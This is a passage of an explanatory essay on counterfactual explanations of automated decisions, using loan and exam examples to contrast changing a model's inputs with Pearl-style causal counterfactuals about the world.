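# Counterfactuals about the model and counterfactuals about the world in explaining automated decisions

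## The model, its inputs and the features of real people

A counterfactual is an if–then statement whose "if" part is untrue, as in "If the rain had held off, the match would have gone ahead." Counterfactuals have become a common way to explain decisions that computers make about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace the practice to a 2014 method for explaining why a program labelled a website adult content. The method found words whose absence would have changed the label. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to decisions about individuals. In their opening example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

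Suppose the applicant had asked what would have had to be different. The bank can answer by changing the salary in the file from £30,000 to £45,000, leaving every other entry alone, and running the program again. This gives a counterfactual about the model. But the applicant may have been asking what would have happened if they had really earned more, which is a counterfactual about the world. The answers can differ because someone with a higher salary would probably also have saved more, borrowed more or moved somewhere more expensive, and the bank would have seen those differences too. In an example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a higher salary also raises savings, so a smaller rise than the one given in the explanation would have been enough. If the higher earner had taken on larger debts instead, even £45,000 might not have been enough.

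### What a trained model is

A trained model is a function *f*, a fixed rule that takes a list of values and returns a prediction. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, imagine a Mr Jones whose bank holds the list {income: $32,000, age: 45, education: graduate}. The model receives only these three entries, so two applicants who share them get the same prediction, however much they differ in other ways.

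Nobody writes the rule by hand. A programmer chooses a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and gathers past cases in which the right answer is on record. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights until the formula's answers come close to the recorded ones. In symbols, training looks for

$$\arg\min_{w} \; \sum_i \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \rho(w)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the list of entries for past case *i*, *y*ᵢ is what happened in that case, ℓ penalises errors in predicting *y*ᵢ, and ρ penalises extreme weights. The weights stay fixed after training. The bank decides yes or no by comparing the model's output with a cut-off, for instance approving everyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above 90 per cent.

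Any regularity in the past cases that helps to guess *y*ᵢ will lower the penalty, whether or not it reflects cause and effect. If people with a certain kind of email address happened to repay more often, a model with access to the address would probably use it. Shmueli and colleagues point out that correlations in the training data are not guaranteed to match the causal processes that produced the data.

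### Inputs and features, predictions and outcomes

"Your income" can mean either the money a person earns or the figure in the bank's file. The figure is an input to the model, which records a real-world feature, the money earned, accurately or not. When a clerk mistypes an applicant's salary or corrects the mistake, only the input changes. A pay rise changes the feature immediately, but the input keeps its old value until someone updates the file.

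Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, build this separation into their notation. They study how to divide the credit for a prediction among the entries used to make it, and they write X̃ⱼ for the true feature of the object and Xⱼ for the corresponding value entered into the algorithm. The two are equal in normal use, so the difference is easy to miss. Having two symbols lets one describe cases in which they differ, such as when somebody retypes an entry.

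"Result" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean the prediction, usually written ŷ, which is what the model returns, including the approval or refusal that follows from the cut-off. It can also mean the outcome, *y*, which is the fact the model is meant to predict, such as whether the borrower repays. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, describe a company whose model screens applicants for a software job by their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company wants to know whether the applicant is qualified, which does not depend on what the model returns. The prediction can therefore change while the outcome stays the same. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) gives the example of keywords in a CV, which may be associated with qualification even though adding them makes nobody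 better at the job.

Lending has a further complication, because an applicant who is refused a loan has nothing to repay. The claim that she would have repaid it is therefore already a counterfactual about the world, even with her income unchanged.

Researchers do not consistently distinguish these words. In the loan example, Wachter and colleagues use "desirable outcome" to mean the bank's approval, which is a prediction. Janzing and colleagues use Y for the algorithm's output and explain in a footnote that it is not a property of the external world.

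### The nearest changed input

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the model returned score *p* because variables V had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; if V had instead had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, "and all other variables had remained constant", the model would have returned score *p*′. For Mr Jones, the changed list might be {income: $35,000, age: 45, education: graduate}, if the extra $3,000 is enough to take him over the bank's threshold.

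An income of ten million would presumably take him over it as well, so the definition needs some way to choose among the lists that succeed. The usual choice is the one closest to the actual list:

$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x'} \; \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here *x* is the actual input, *x*′ a candidate replacement, *y*′ the wanted decision, and dist a measure of the distance between two lists. This is still the standard form. König and colleagues use it with a cost in place of the distance, and Karimi and colleagues add an optional condition that *x*′ be plausible. To solve it in practice, Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + dist(*x*, *x*′) and raise λ, the weight on missing the target, until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′.

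The procedure closely resembles training, except that it adjusts the case instead of the weights. The same optimisation software does both. The search needs the function, the starting list, the target and a distance, and none of these contains information about how a person's income, savings and age depend on one another.

In the paper's first experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race (coded 0 for white and 1 for black), their grade-point average before law school, and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They then searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, the search set race to 0.3 for one student, 0.9 for another and −1.0 for a third. When they forced race to be either 0 or 1, the search returned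 grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4.

A better distance measure, which divides the change in each entry by that entry's typical spread in the data and adds up the results, gave sensible-looking answers. One student would have had an average predicted grade with an LSAT score of 34 instead of 39. For the two black students, the nearest list of entries had both a higher LSAT score and a different race. This is useful because it shows that the model's predictions depended on race. But no student could act on it, and it doesn't show how either student's schooling or test score would have turned out if they had lived as a white person.

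It is therefore odd that Wachter and colleagues describe their method in terms of worlds. They call a counterfactual a statement of "how the world would have to be different" and refer throughout to the "closest possible world". The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. Lewis compared entire worlds, but the formula compares lists of entries, and changing one entry while keeping the others fixed may describe a person who could not exist.

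The paper starts from a condition on belief: if *q* were false, S would not believe *p*. For example, S might trust somebody for being a Capricorn, in which case the star sign explains the trust even though it has no bearing on whether the trust is deserved. The paper states that such counterfactuals describe only S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality, and that one can make them without knowing of any causal relation between *q* and *p*. Replacing S with a model gives a definition of a counterfactual about the model. The paper also warns that when a higher income comes from a change of career, other entries in the person's data may change too and make the explanation an unreliable guide to future behaviour.

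That warning got less attention than it deserved. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists easily overlooked assumptions, the first being that a recommended change to an input clearly corresponds to something a person can do. Some later definitions leave out the world entirely. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for example, defines a counterfactual as the "closest" alternative input that yields a different outcome, where "outcome" again means the prediction.

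### Structural causal models

To work out what would have happened if someone's income had really been different, we need an account of how a person's features cause one another. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and background factors. Despite its name, it has little in common with a trained model. Its equations are claims about the world, and they can be wrong even when they fit the data perfectly.

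Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, begins with a disease and one of its symptoms. Write D for the severity of the disease and S for the severity of the symptom:

$$D = U_D$$
$$S = \beta D + U_S$$

The number β is how much the symptom worsens for each unit of disease. The background factors U_D and U_S stand for everything else that affects the disease and the symptom, such as a patient's genes or living conditions. They are usually unobserved, but they are as real as the disease. Given their values for a particular patient, the equations determine D and S. If β is 2 and the patient has U_D = 3 and U_S = 1, then D is 3 and S is 7.

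Algebra lets us rewrite the second line as D = (S − U_S)/β. The numbers still agree, but read as a causal claim, the new line would mean that symptoms produce diseases. To rule that out, we draw an arrow from D to S and none from S to D. Leaving out the arrow from S to D amounts to claiming that the symptom has no influence on the disease. Records of who has which disease and which symptoms cannot establish that claim, so it has to rest on an experiment or an assumption. As Pearl puts it, we cannot learn from the joint distribution of the two whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease.

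An intervention, written do(S = *s*) in Pearl's notation, sets a variable from outside. It replaces that variable's equation with the constant *s* and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the diagram, this removes the arrows that point into the variable. If a drug abolishes the symptom in the patient above, do(S = 0), the disease stays at 3. If the disease is cured, do(D = 0), the symptom falls from 7 to 1, which is what the background factors alone would cause. Setting a value differs from observing it. A doctor who observes that a patient has no symptoms has some reason to think the patient healthy, but not if the doctor has just suppressed the symptoms.

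The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to make the same point, that an intervention on a variable can affect only what comes after it along the causal arrows. The knob sets the gas level, the gas and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If someone turns the knob to high but forces the flame to low by some other means, the meat comes out rare while the gas level stays on high.

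In the loan example, income corresponds to the disease and savings to the symptom. An intervention on income also changes savings, and the refused applicant had this kind of change in mind. Retyping the salary in the bank's file is an intervention too, because it overrides the usual way a salary gets into the file, but it changes the recorded income, not the true income. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the algorithm's output. In their notation, arrows run from the true income X̃ⱼ to the entry Xⱼ and from the entry to the prediction. Setting the entry cuts the arrow from the true income, so the applicant's savings and the entry that records them don't change. Setting the true income also changes the savings, and the model receives both changes as inputs.

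## Counterfactuals about the world and Pearl's ladder of causation

The refused applicant wants to know what a higher income would have done in their own case, given the salary, savings and refusal they actually had. That is harder to answer than how savings respond to income in general. Pearl arranges questions about cause and effect on a "ladder of causation" and puts the applicant's kind at the top. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe the three rungs as seeing, doing and imagining:

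| Rung | Formula | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | $P(y \mid x)$ | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
| Doing | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Imagining | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* among cases where X happens to be *x*, and P(*y* | do(*x*)) is its probability when someone sets X to *x*. In the formula for imagining, *y*ₓ means that Y would have been *y* if X had been *x*. The part after the bar records that X was in fact *x*′ and Y was *y*′. The headache sufferer took the aspirin and recovered, and we want to know how the same headache would have gone without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, had already sorted causal questions into these levels,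 each requiring more detailed information than the one below.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients who take the drug always live, and other patients who take it always die. Doctors mostly prescribe it to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this population. The drug looks excellent in the hospital's records, since 74 per cent of treated patients live, against 32 per cent of the untreated. Yet if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would live, against 40 per cent if nobody did. Treated patients do better in the records because doctors have mostly been giving the drug to the people it helps.

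Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2 per cent would have lived if they had taken it. Of those who went without it and lived, about 89 per cent would have died on it. Giving everyone the drug would therefore be disastrous, but the doctors were right to prescribe it as they did. Neither the survival records nor a trial that ignored blood pressure would show this.

These figures come from the full set of equations, which the example supplies. A researcher normally has only data, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one rung almost never settle the questions on a higher one. Experiments would be enough to answer any counterfactual if two structural causal models that give the same answers to every question about doing also had to give the same answers about imagining. The theorem states that the cases in which this holds have measure zero, so a structural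 causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

In exceptional cases, such as when X is a coin flip and Y copies X, experiments determine every counterfactual about the two variables. Despite the theorem, researchers also often estimate the effects of interventions from observational data, but they have to add assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables affect which. Observation provides data about seeing and randomised trials provide data about doing, but there is often no such source for imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the definition of a counterfactual can determine its answer even when no available experiment could measure it.

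### Three steps to a structural counterfactual

When we do have the equations, Pearl's method for working out a structural counterfactual has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the person's background factors from what actually happened.
2. Intervene to give the feature in question its new value.
3. Recompute the other features from the altered equations and the background factors found in step 1.

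Karimi and colleagues write the whole procedure in one line:

$$x^{\text{SCF}} = \mathbb{F}_A\big(\mathbb{F}^{-1}(x)\big)$$

Here 𝔽 stands for the equations that turn background factors into features. The inverse, 𝔽⁻¹, recovers the background factors from the person's actual features *x*, and 𝔽 with the subscript A stands for the equations after the intervention. The answer is about the same person because the background factors are carried over unchanged.

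Their loan example needs only two lines:

$$\text{approve if } \; \text{salary} + 5 \times \text{savings} \ge 225{,}000$$
$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U$$

The upper line is the bank's model. The lower line is a claim about how people behave, where U is the background factor for savings. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so their score is 200,000 and the bank refuses the application.

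The applicant's salary alone would give savings of 0.3 × 75,000 = $22,500. They have $2,500 more than that, so U is 2,500. If we set the salary to $85,000, the savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000. The score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough.

If the bank retypes the salary and leaves the savings at $25,000, the salary entry has to rise to $100,000 before the model approves. An extra dollar in the salary entry adds one point to the score, while an extra dollar of real salary adds 2.5 points, because it also raises savings by 30 cents and each dollar of savings adds five points. The applicant is 25,000 points short, so the salary entry would have to rise by $25,000, but the real salary by only $10,000.

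The two calculations agree for savings because only the bank's decision depends on savings in the example. Either way, the applicant needs $30,000 in savings. A standard search for the nearest changed input returns this answer, since $5,000 is the smallest change that works. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of the feature. By that measure, the extra savings take about twice as much effort as the pay rise.

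The example also shows what is lost by stopping at the second rung. Karimi and colleagues give U a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2,500. Suppose we pick someone at random and set their salary to $85,000. Their savings will be $25,500 on average, and the bank will approve them only if their U is at least 2,500, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. For our applicant, approval is certain, because we know from step 1 that their U is 2,500. If the bank based its advice on the second rung and aimed only for even odds of approval, it would have to tell this applicant to earn $90,000.

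Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, used the procedure to check explanations. Smith simulated students from known equations, trained a model on the data and used a standard program to find input changes that would reverse the model's prediction. When Smith put those changes through the equations, the answer conflicted with the model's in 30 per cent of cases. The percentage is weak evidence about real applications, because there were only 30 cases and Smith chose the equations' coefficients arbitrarily. The equations also determined whether a student really passed, so some conflicts could reflect errors in the model's predictions as well as effects of one feature on another.

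### Why experiments may not be enough

The calculation for the loan applicant relied on U staying at 2,500 after the pay rise and counting in the same way as before. No data on salaries and savings could have confirmed that. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show the difficulty with two structural causal models that differ in a single sign. In both, X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the system accepts anyone whose W is at least 1. The background factor U has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The equations for W are:

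$$\text{Model A:} \quad W = X + U$$
$$\text{Model B:} \quad W = X + U \;\text{ if } X = 0, \qquad W = X - U \;\text{ if } X = 1$$

X could record whether someone has taken a training course, and W could be their test score. Scores are centred on 0 for people who have not taken the course and on 1 for those who have. Because a normal distribution is symmetrical, adding U gives the same spread of scores as subtracting it, so the two structural causal models produce identical records. They also give the same experimental results. If we sent a random group on the course, half would be accepted under either model.

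Someone who hasn't taken the course and has a score of 0.5 has a U of 0.5 under both sets of equations. If they had taken the course, they would have scored 1.5 under A and been accepted, but 0.5 under B and been refused. We couldn't find out which is right even with an unlimited number of trials, because each participant either takes the course or doesn't, and we never see the same person's score both ways. Knowing the system's rule doesn't help either, because the rule is the same in both cases and all the uncertainty is about how W responds to X.

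We can do the same to the loan example. Suppose U adds to people's savings when they earn less than $80,000 and subtracts from their savings when they earn more. Every table of salaries and savings would look the same as before, and so would the results of every experiment that changed people's salaries. But at $85,000 our applicant would have 25,500 − 2,500 = $23,000 in savings and a score of 200,000, the same score that got them refused.

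Probably nobody's saving habits reverse at $80,000, but we know this from our experience of people, not from the data. Milder versions of the problem are plausible. One applicant may save more than most because they live with their parents, and a pay rise may let them move out. Another may save the same extra amount out of habit and continue to do so after a pay rise. The two have the same salary, savings and U, but a pay rise would affect their savings differently.

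*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) draws a general conclusion from a similar pair of structural causal models. If the features a person changes affect other features, nobody can in general guarantee that an action will reverse the decision without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. The paper proposes two methods that don't require a guarantee. The first assumes that background factors add to the rest of the equation, as U does in the loan example, and gives a probability of success that allows for uncertainty about the equation's shape. The second makes no assumption about the equations and estimates the average effect of the action on people similar to the applicant. It needs only the causal diagram and data, but its estimate is about doing, the second rung of Pearl's ladder, so an action that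 helps the group on average may still be bad advice for the applicant.

Even choosing the similar people takes care. Plečko and colleagues describe an applicant with four features, all 0, who needs a total of at least 2.5 for approval. The applicant changes two features to 1, and one of these causes a third feature to become 1 in half of all cases. The applicant therefore has an even chance of reaching a total of 3, and the three-step method correctly returns one half. An estimate based on people who have the two new values and match the applicant on everything else would be zero, because all of those people have a total of 2. This matching keeps the third feature at 0, but the applicant's third feature was 0 only because its cause was missing.

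Most practical methods therefore add an assumption about individuals. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on predicting physical systems, treats additive background factors as an especially simple case, because the part of an observation that the equation leaves unexplained can be reused under a different action. It also gives conditions under which this reuse fails. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same difficulty for robots. Two structural causal models can match on every visible movement but differ on which hidden friction or contact produced a particular one, and they will then also differ on what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

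### Applying again under changed conditions

Karimi and colleagues treat "what would have been" and "what will be" as the same calculation, provided that the laws governing the world do not change. This is convenient for giving advice, since an applicant can't change last year's income but may be able to earn more next year. Plečko and colleagues object that the applicant's background factors also have to stay the same. Some of these usually change between one application and the next.

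Their example is a student who skips the teaching assistants' office hours and fails an exam. The score is

$$T = X + 2A - S + R$$

where X is 1 for students who went to office hours and 0 for the rest, A is ability, S is stress and R is sleep. The last three are background factors, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 1. Our student scored 0. By the three-step method, ability, stress and sleep together contributed 0, so going to office hours would have raised the score to 1 and the student would have passed.

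Two weeks later the student goes to office hours and retakes the exam. Ability is the same as before, but stress and sleep are not, and nobody knows how much each of them contributed to the first result. If stress and sleep take new values from the same distributions, the student's score has an average of 1 and can fall on either side of it, so the probability of passing is one half. It is still true that the student would have passed the first exam with office hours, but this doesn't guarantee passing the second. Even without office hours, the student might get a different score on the retake, whereas replaying the first exam with the same background factors would always give the original score.

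Plečko and colleagues split the background factors into a fixed part, such as ability, and a part that takes new values after the person acts, such as sleep. The standard structural counterfactual is then the special case in which everything is fixed. If nothing is fixed, we can learn nothing from the first result about the person's background factors at the second attempt. Most real cases will lie in between. In the loan example, if the applicant's U next year has the same spread as this year's and a correlation of 0.5 with it, we would expect a U of only 1,250, and the chance that a salary of $85,000 will be enough would fall from certainty to about 28 per cent.

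One advantage of this approach is that part of it can be tested. We never see the same exam taken both with and without office hours, but we do see people apply, act and apply again. Their before-and-after records show how closely a person's second result follows the first, which we can't learn from ordinary records or a normal trial. When the part that stays fixed between attempts is large, these records come close to showing the counterfactual.

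This approach adds another unknown, which is how a person's background factors at the second attempt relate to those at the first. Without before-and-after records, Plečko and colleagues have to assume that the part of these factors that changes comes from the same distribution as before. That assumption fails if people are more anxious at a retake, or if they do better on a standardised test because they have taken it before. Even when it holds, ordinary records don't show how strongly the two attempts are related, so an adviser can only try several values for the strength of that relationship and see how much the answer changes. Before-and-after records cover only people whom the system refused the first time, so any estimate from them has to correct for that.

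Which of the two calculations to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether last year's salary was why they were refused the loan should keep last year's background factors, while someone deciding whether to take a second job before reapplying should allow for changes in those factors.

### Backtracking counterfactuals

All the calculations so far change a feature by overriding the equation that normally sets it, but there is another way to imagine a different salary. If the laws of nature and the earlier conditions together determine everything that happens, then a different outcome requires either a broken law or different earlier conditions. David Lewis chose the first option, with "small miracles" that break a law just long enough to make the "if" part true. Pearl's interventions replace the miracle with a change to one equation. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022),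 in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work out the second option, in which the causal laws stay the same and the background factors change.

They compare the two on one of Pearl's examples. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if A had not shot? If we intervene on A, the captain has still given the signal and B still shoots, so the prisoner dies. If we instead keep all the laws, A would have held fire only if the captain had given no signal, and the captain would have given no signal only if the court had given no order. B would then not have shot either, and the prisoner would be alive.

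In the loan example, "if the applicant had had $30,000 in savings" can be read as an intervention or as a backtracking counterfactual. Under an intervention, the salary is still $75,000, as if a relative had given the applicant $5,000. Under a backtracking counterfactual, the extra savings must come from their usual causes. U might have been 7,500 instead of 2,500 with the salary unchanged, or the salary might have been about $91,700 with U unchanged. Any number of combinations of changes to both would also produce $30,000 in savings.

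To choose among them, we need a measure of how close each alternative set of background factors is to the actual one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues supply it as a probability distribution over the alternatives. In one of their calculations, X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z, and the observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. If Y had been 3, the average value of X would have been

$$1 + \frac{r}{1+r}$$

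where *r* is the variance we allow for changes in U_X divided by the variance we allow for changes in U_Y. If the two are equally free to change, X would have been 1.5 and Z would have been 3.5. If U_X can hardly change at all, the answers approach X = 1 and Z = 3, which is what an intervention on Y gives. If only U_X can change, they approach 2 and 4. The result therefore depends on a choice that the data do not make for us.

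In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which uses models built on Lewis's closest possible worlds, backtracking appears as soon as the closest world can have different background conditions. People seem to use both backtracking and non-backtracking readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of the imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects.

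They recommend backtracking for understanding or contesting a decision. We would start from the decision the applicant wanted and ask which features would most probably have led to it. In the loan example, the applicant could have reached a score of 225,000 in two simple ways if people still saved as they normally do. They could have earned $85,000 and had $28,000 in savings, with the same U as before, or earned $75,000 and had $30,000 in savings, with a larger U. The retyped file, with a salary of $100,000 and savings of $25,000, also reaches 225,000. But someone with that file would have a U of −5,000, which is two standard deviations below average, while the actual applicant's U is one standard deviation above. When backtracking, we would pass over this file because it requires larger changes to both the salary and U than a salary of $85,000 does.

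The main attraction of backtracking counterfactuals for explanation is that they keep the causal laws, so they tend to describe people who could plausibly exist. They also require less causal knowledge than interventions, because we have to know which combinations of features the background factors produce, but not which features cause which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two structural causal models with the same combinations have the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if the arrows in one point the opposite way. They also suggest trying backtracking in the study of fairness, where some researchers doubt that an intervention on a person's race is meaningful.

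The method needs a measure of closeness, and it cannot answer some counterfactuals. If Y always equals X, for example, no change to the background factors could make them differ, but an intervention could. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined method that allows both kinds of change, but they leave its details to later work.

A more serious problem for the refused applicant is that backtracking gives the same answers whichever way the causal arrows point, so it can't be used to work out what to do. Suppose that salary and savings always rise and fall together. This could be because higher pay leads to more saving, because people with savings can hold out for better jobs, or because a rich family provides both. Backtracking gives the same counterfactuals in all three cases, but a pay rise would increase the applicant's savings only in the first. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept this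 and recommend interventions for advice about how to get a loan.

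## Counterfactuals about the model

The refused applicant in the loan example needed a real salary of $85,000, or a salary entry of $100,000 in the bank's file. We could find the second figure from the bank's rule alone, but to find the first we also had to know how people's savings respond to their pay. Janzing and colleagues argue that, in general, anyone who has the model can work out the effect of setting any entry without knowing how the real features affect one another. They made the argument in a dispute over Shapley values, a method for dividing a prediction among the inputs, but it can be stated separately. It rests on the same three premises as the example of the retyped salary: an entry and the real-world feature it records are different variables, the entries cause the model's output, and setting one entry leaves the others as they were.

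When a model predicts a disease from a patient's symptoms, the disease causes the symptoms, but the entries recording those symptoms cause the prediction. Both can be true because a symptom and its entry are different things, as are the disease and its prediction. If we used one variable for both a symptom and its entry, we would need to know about the patient's body to say what happens when someone edits the entry.

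The model's past records can still mislead us about which inputs affect its output. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model has two inputs and returns the first one unchanged, so *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. Every file whose second input is 1 has therefore received an output of 1, and an observer might conclude that the second input matters. But we can work out from *f* alone that if both inputs are 0 and we change the second to 1, the output is still 0.

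The claim that other entries stay the same is the easiest to get wrong in practice. Many lenders' systems calculate some entries, such as the ratio of debt to income, from others, so retyping the salary would also change the ratio. The conclusion still holds, because this dependence is in the software and the bank can look it up. But whoever reports the result has to say whether the ratio was allowed to change.

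### A causal system with nothing hidden

The same reasoning extends to the inside of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe a neural network as a structural causal model in which "the compute graph is the causal graph". The compute graph shows which calculations feed into which. The inputs serve as the background factors, and every later value has an equation. To intervene, we overwrite a value and recalculate everything after it. They add that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data.

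Researchers tried such interventions on a language model with seven billion weights. When they overwrote the output of one layer (a stage of the calculation), a later layer often partly compensated. A layer that contributed a lot to the answer could therefore look unimportant when they removed it. So even inside a computer, it matters whether we hold other values fixed or let them respond. This problem doesn't arise for the input entries, because nothing inside the network causes them.

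Pearl's three steps for a structural counterfactual become very easy here. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that his structural causal models put all the probability in the background factors. For a trained model, those factors are the entries in the file, so we don't have to infer them. We set the new entries and run *f*. If *x* is the actual list, *y* the actual prediction and *x*′ the changed list, then

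$$P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid x, y) \;=\; P(Y = y' \mid do(x')) \;=\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x') = y' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The left-hand side is the probability of a counterfactual, and the middle one is the probability of an outcome under an intervention. They are equal because the actual file and prediction add no information about what *f* does with a different file. Experiments could not settle the case of the training course because each person had an unseen background factor. A fixed function with a known input has no such factor, so it is one of the rare cases in which experiments can settle every counterfactual.

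Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reports that everyone accepts this for programs that always give the same output for the same input. To find out what such a program would have returned, we run it again. (Programs that pick their output partly at random, as chatbots usually do, are more difficult.)

Questions on the two rungs have the same answer only when we know every entry in the list. If we set the salary entry to $100,000 in a randomly chosen file, the bank's model approves only if the savings entry is at least $25,000. We don't know that entry, so we can give only a probability of approval. We know that our applicant's savings entry is $25,000, so we can say that the model would approve.

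We can run the model even on a file that nobody could have. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment, the search produced a student with a grade-point average of −1.6. No records could show how such students usually do, but the network still returned a prediction. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* that choosing an input freely has to count as an intervention, not an observation. They also note that this intervention requires no special causal knowledge, since we can inspect every variable in the model.

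All of this assumes that *f* stays the same. If the bank has retrained its model since the refusal, running the new version shows nothing about the old decision. Running *f* also doesn't show what the model would have been like with different training data. *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman 2026) gives the example of face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Developers traced this to training photographs that mostly showed people with light skin, and reduced the gap by making the photographs more representative. They had to train a model again to test this kind of explanation.

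### Running the model and searching for the nearest change

To choose a counterfactual explanation, a bank needs a measure of distance as well as the model. "With a salary entry of $100,000, the model would have approved" and "with a savings entry of $30,000, the model would have approved" are both true, and the bank can check each with a single run. A search for the nearest change returns the savings entry if a dollar of savings and a dollar of salary count equally. It returns the salary entry if a dollar of savings counts for more than five times as much, even though the model and the facts about it are the same.

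The search may also use knowledge of the world. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) looks for a list that is similar to the actual one, gets a different prediction and respects the causal structure of the inputs. To respect that structure, it assumes that we know every structural equation for the features. But once the search has proposed a list, we need only the model to get its prediction for that list.

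Tull and colleagues deny that the result of such a search is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, although many papers describe it that way. Such a counterfactual would include the effects of the new salary. Suppose the bank's explanation is the list with a salary of $100,000 and savings of $25,000. A change in salary alone could not have given our applicant this list, because it would also have raised their savings to $32,500.

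The list with $30,000 in savings passes this test, because savings affect no other feature in the example. But nobody could tell from the bank's rule that this list passes and the other fails, because that depends on how the features affect one another, which the rule doesn't describe. Tull and colleagues therefore conclude that a changed input and its prediction are not a well-defined counterfactual relative to the model alone.

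They are right if "salary" means what the applicant earns. If it means the entry in the file, I see no obstacle, because changing that entry alone does produce the list, and Pearl's definition applies to a diagram in which the entries are separate variables. Tull and colleagues use a single variable for the feature and its entry, so their diagram can't represent this reading. We could also keep to real salaries and intervene on savings as well, so that the applicant earns $100,000 but still has only $25,000 saved, though few applicants are asking about that case.

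### A machine or a piece of mathematics

Janzing and colleagues treat the model as a causal system. Buijsman counters that a trained model is a mathematical object, and that mathematical objects don't cause anything. Training fits a function to data, and people who ask for an explanation usually want to understand that function. The same program can also run on many different computers, and since any of them may run it wrongly, the program must be something other than what happens in the computer.

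Erasmus and colleagues, whom Buijsman quotes, take the opposite view. They describe a program for examining mammograms as a series of causal processes that begins when someone feeds in the image. Buijsman accepts that such processes occur in every computer that runs the program, but denies that an explanation of the model is about them.

Buijsman accepts counterfactuals about the model. The philosopher James Woodward requires, roughly, that an intervention on X change X, override everything else that normally sets X, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to other causes of Y. Buijsman replaces "causes" with "depends on" in these conditions and finds that a change to a model's input can meet all of them.

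The harder problem is that explanation runs one way, from the entries in the file to the refusal, while an equation can be solved either way, as we saw with the disease and its symptom. Some philosophers reply that the two directions still differ, because an input fixes the output but many different inputs would give the same output. Buijsman answers that searching for the nearest changed input removes this difference, because the search picks out one input for each desired output. "Had the model approved, the savings entry would have been $30,000" would then be as good as "Had the savings entry been $30,000, the model would have approved."

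Buijsman's own solution relies on a program's order of execution. Any computer that runs the program must read the entries before it calculates the output, and overwriting the output doesn't change the entries. This seems right, but as Buijsman acknowledges, it takes the direction of explanation from the causal processes in computers. The mathematical view therefore gives the same answers as the causal one whenever the computer works properly.

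The difference matters when something goes wrong. Suppose an applicant has a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000, just enough for approval, but a server fault cuts the savings to $2,800 before the calculation, and the bank refuses the loan. *f* approves the loan when run on the correct file, so no change to the entries was needed. On Buijsman's view, the refusal was never the model's output for that file, while on the causal view, the fault was one of the causes of the refusal. Either way, the bank has to examine the actual run as well as the function.

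### How much a changed input explains

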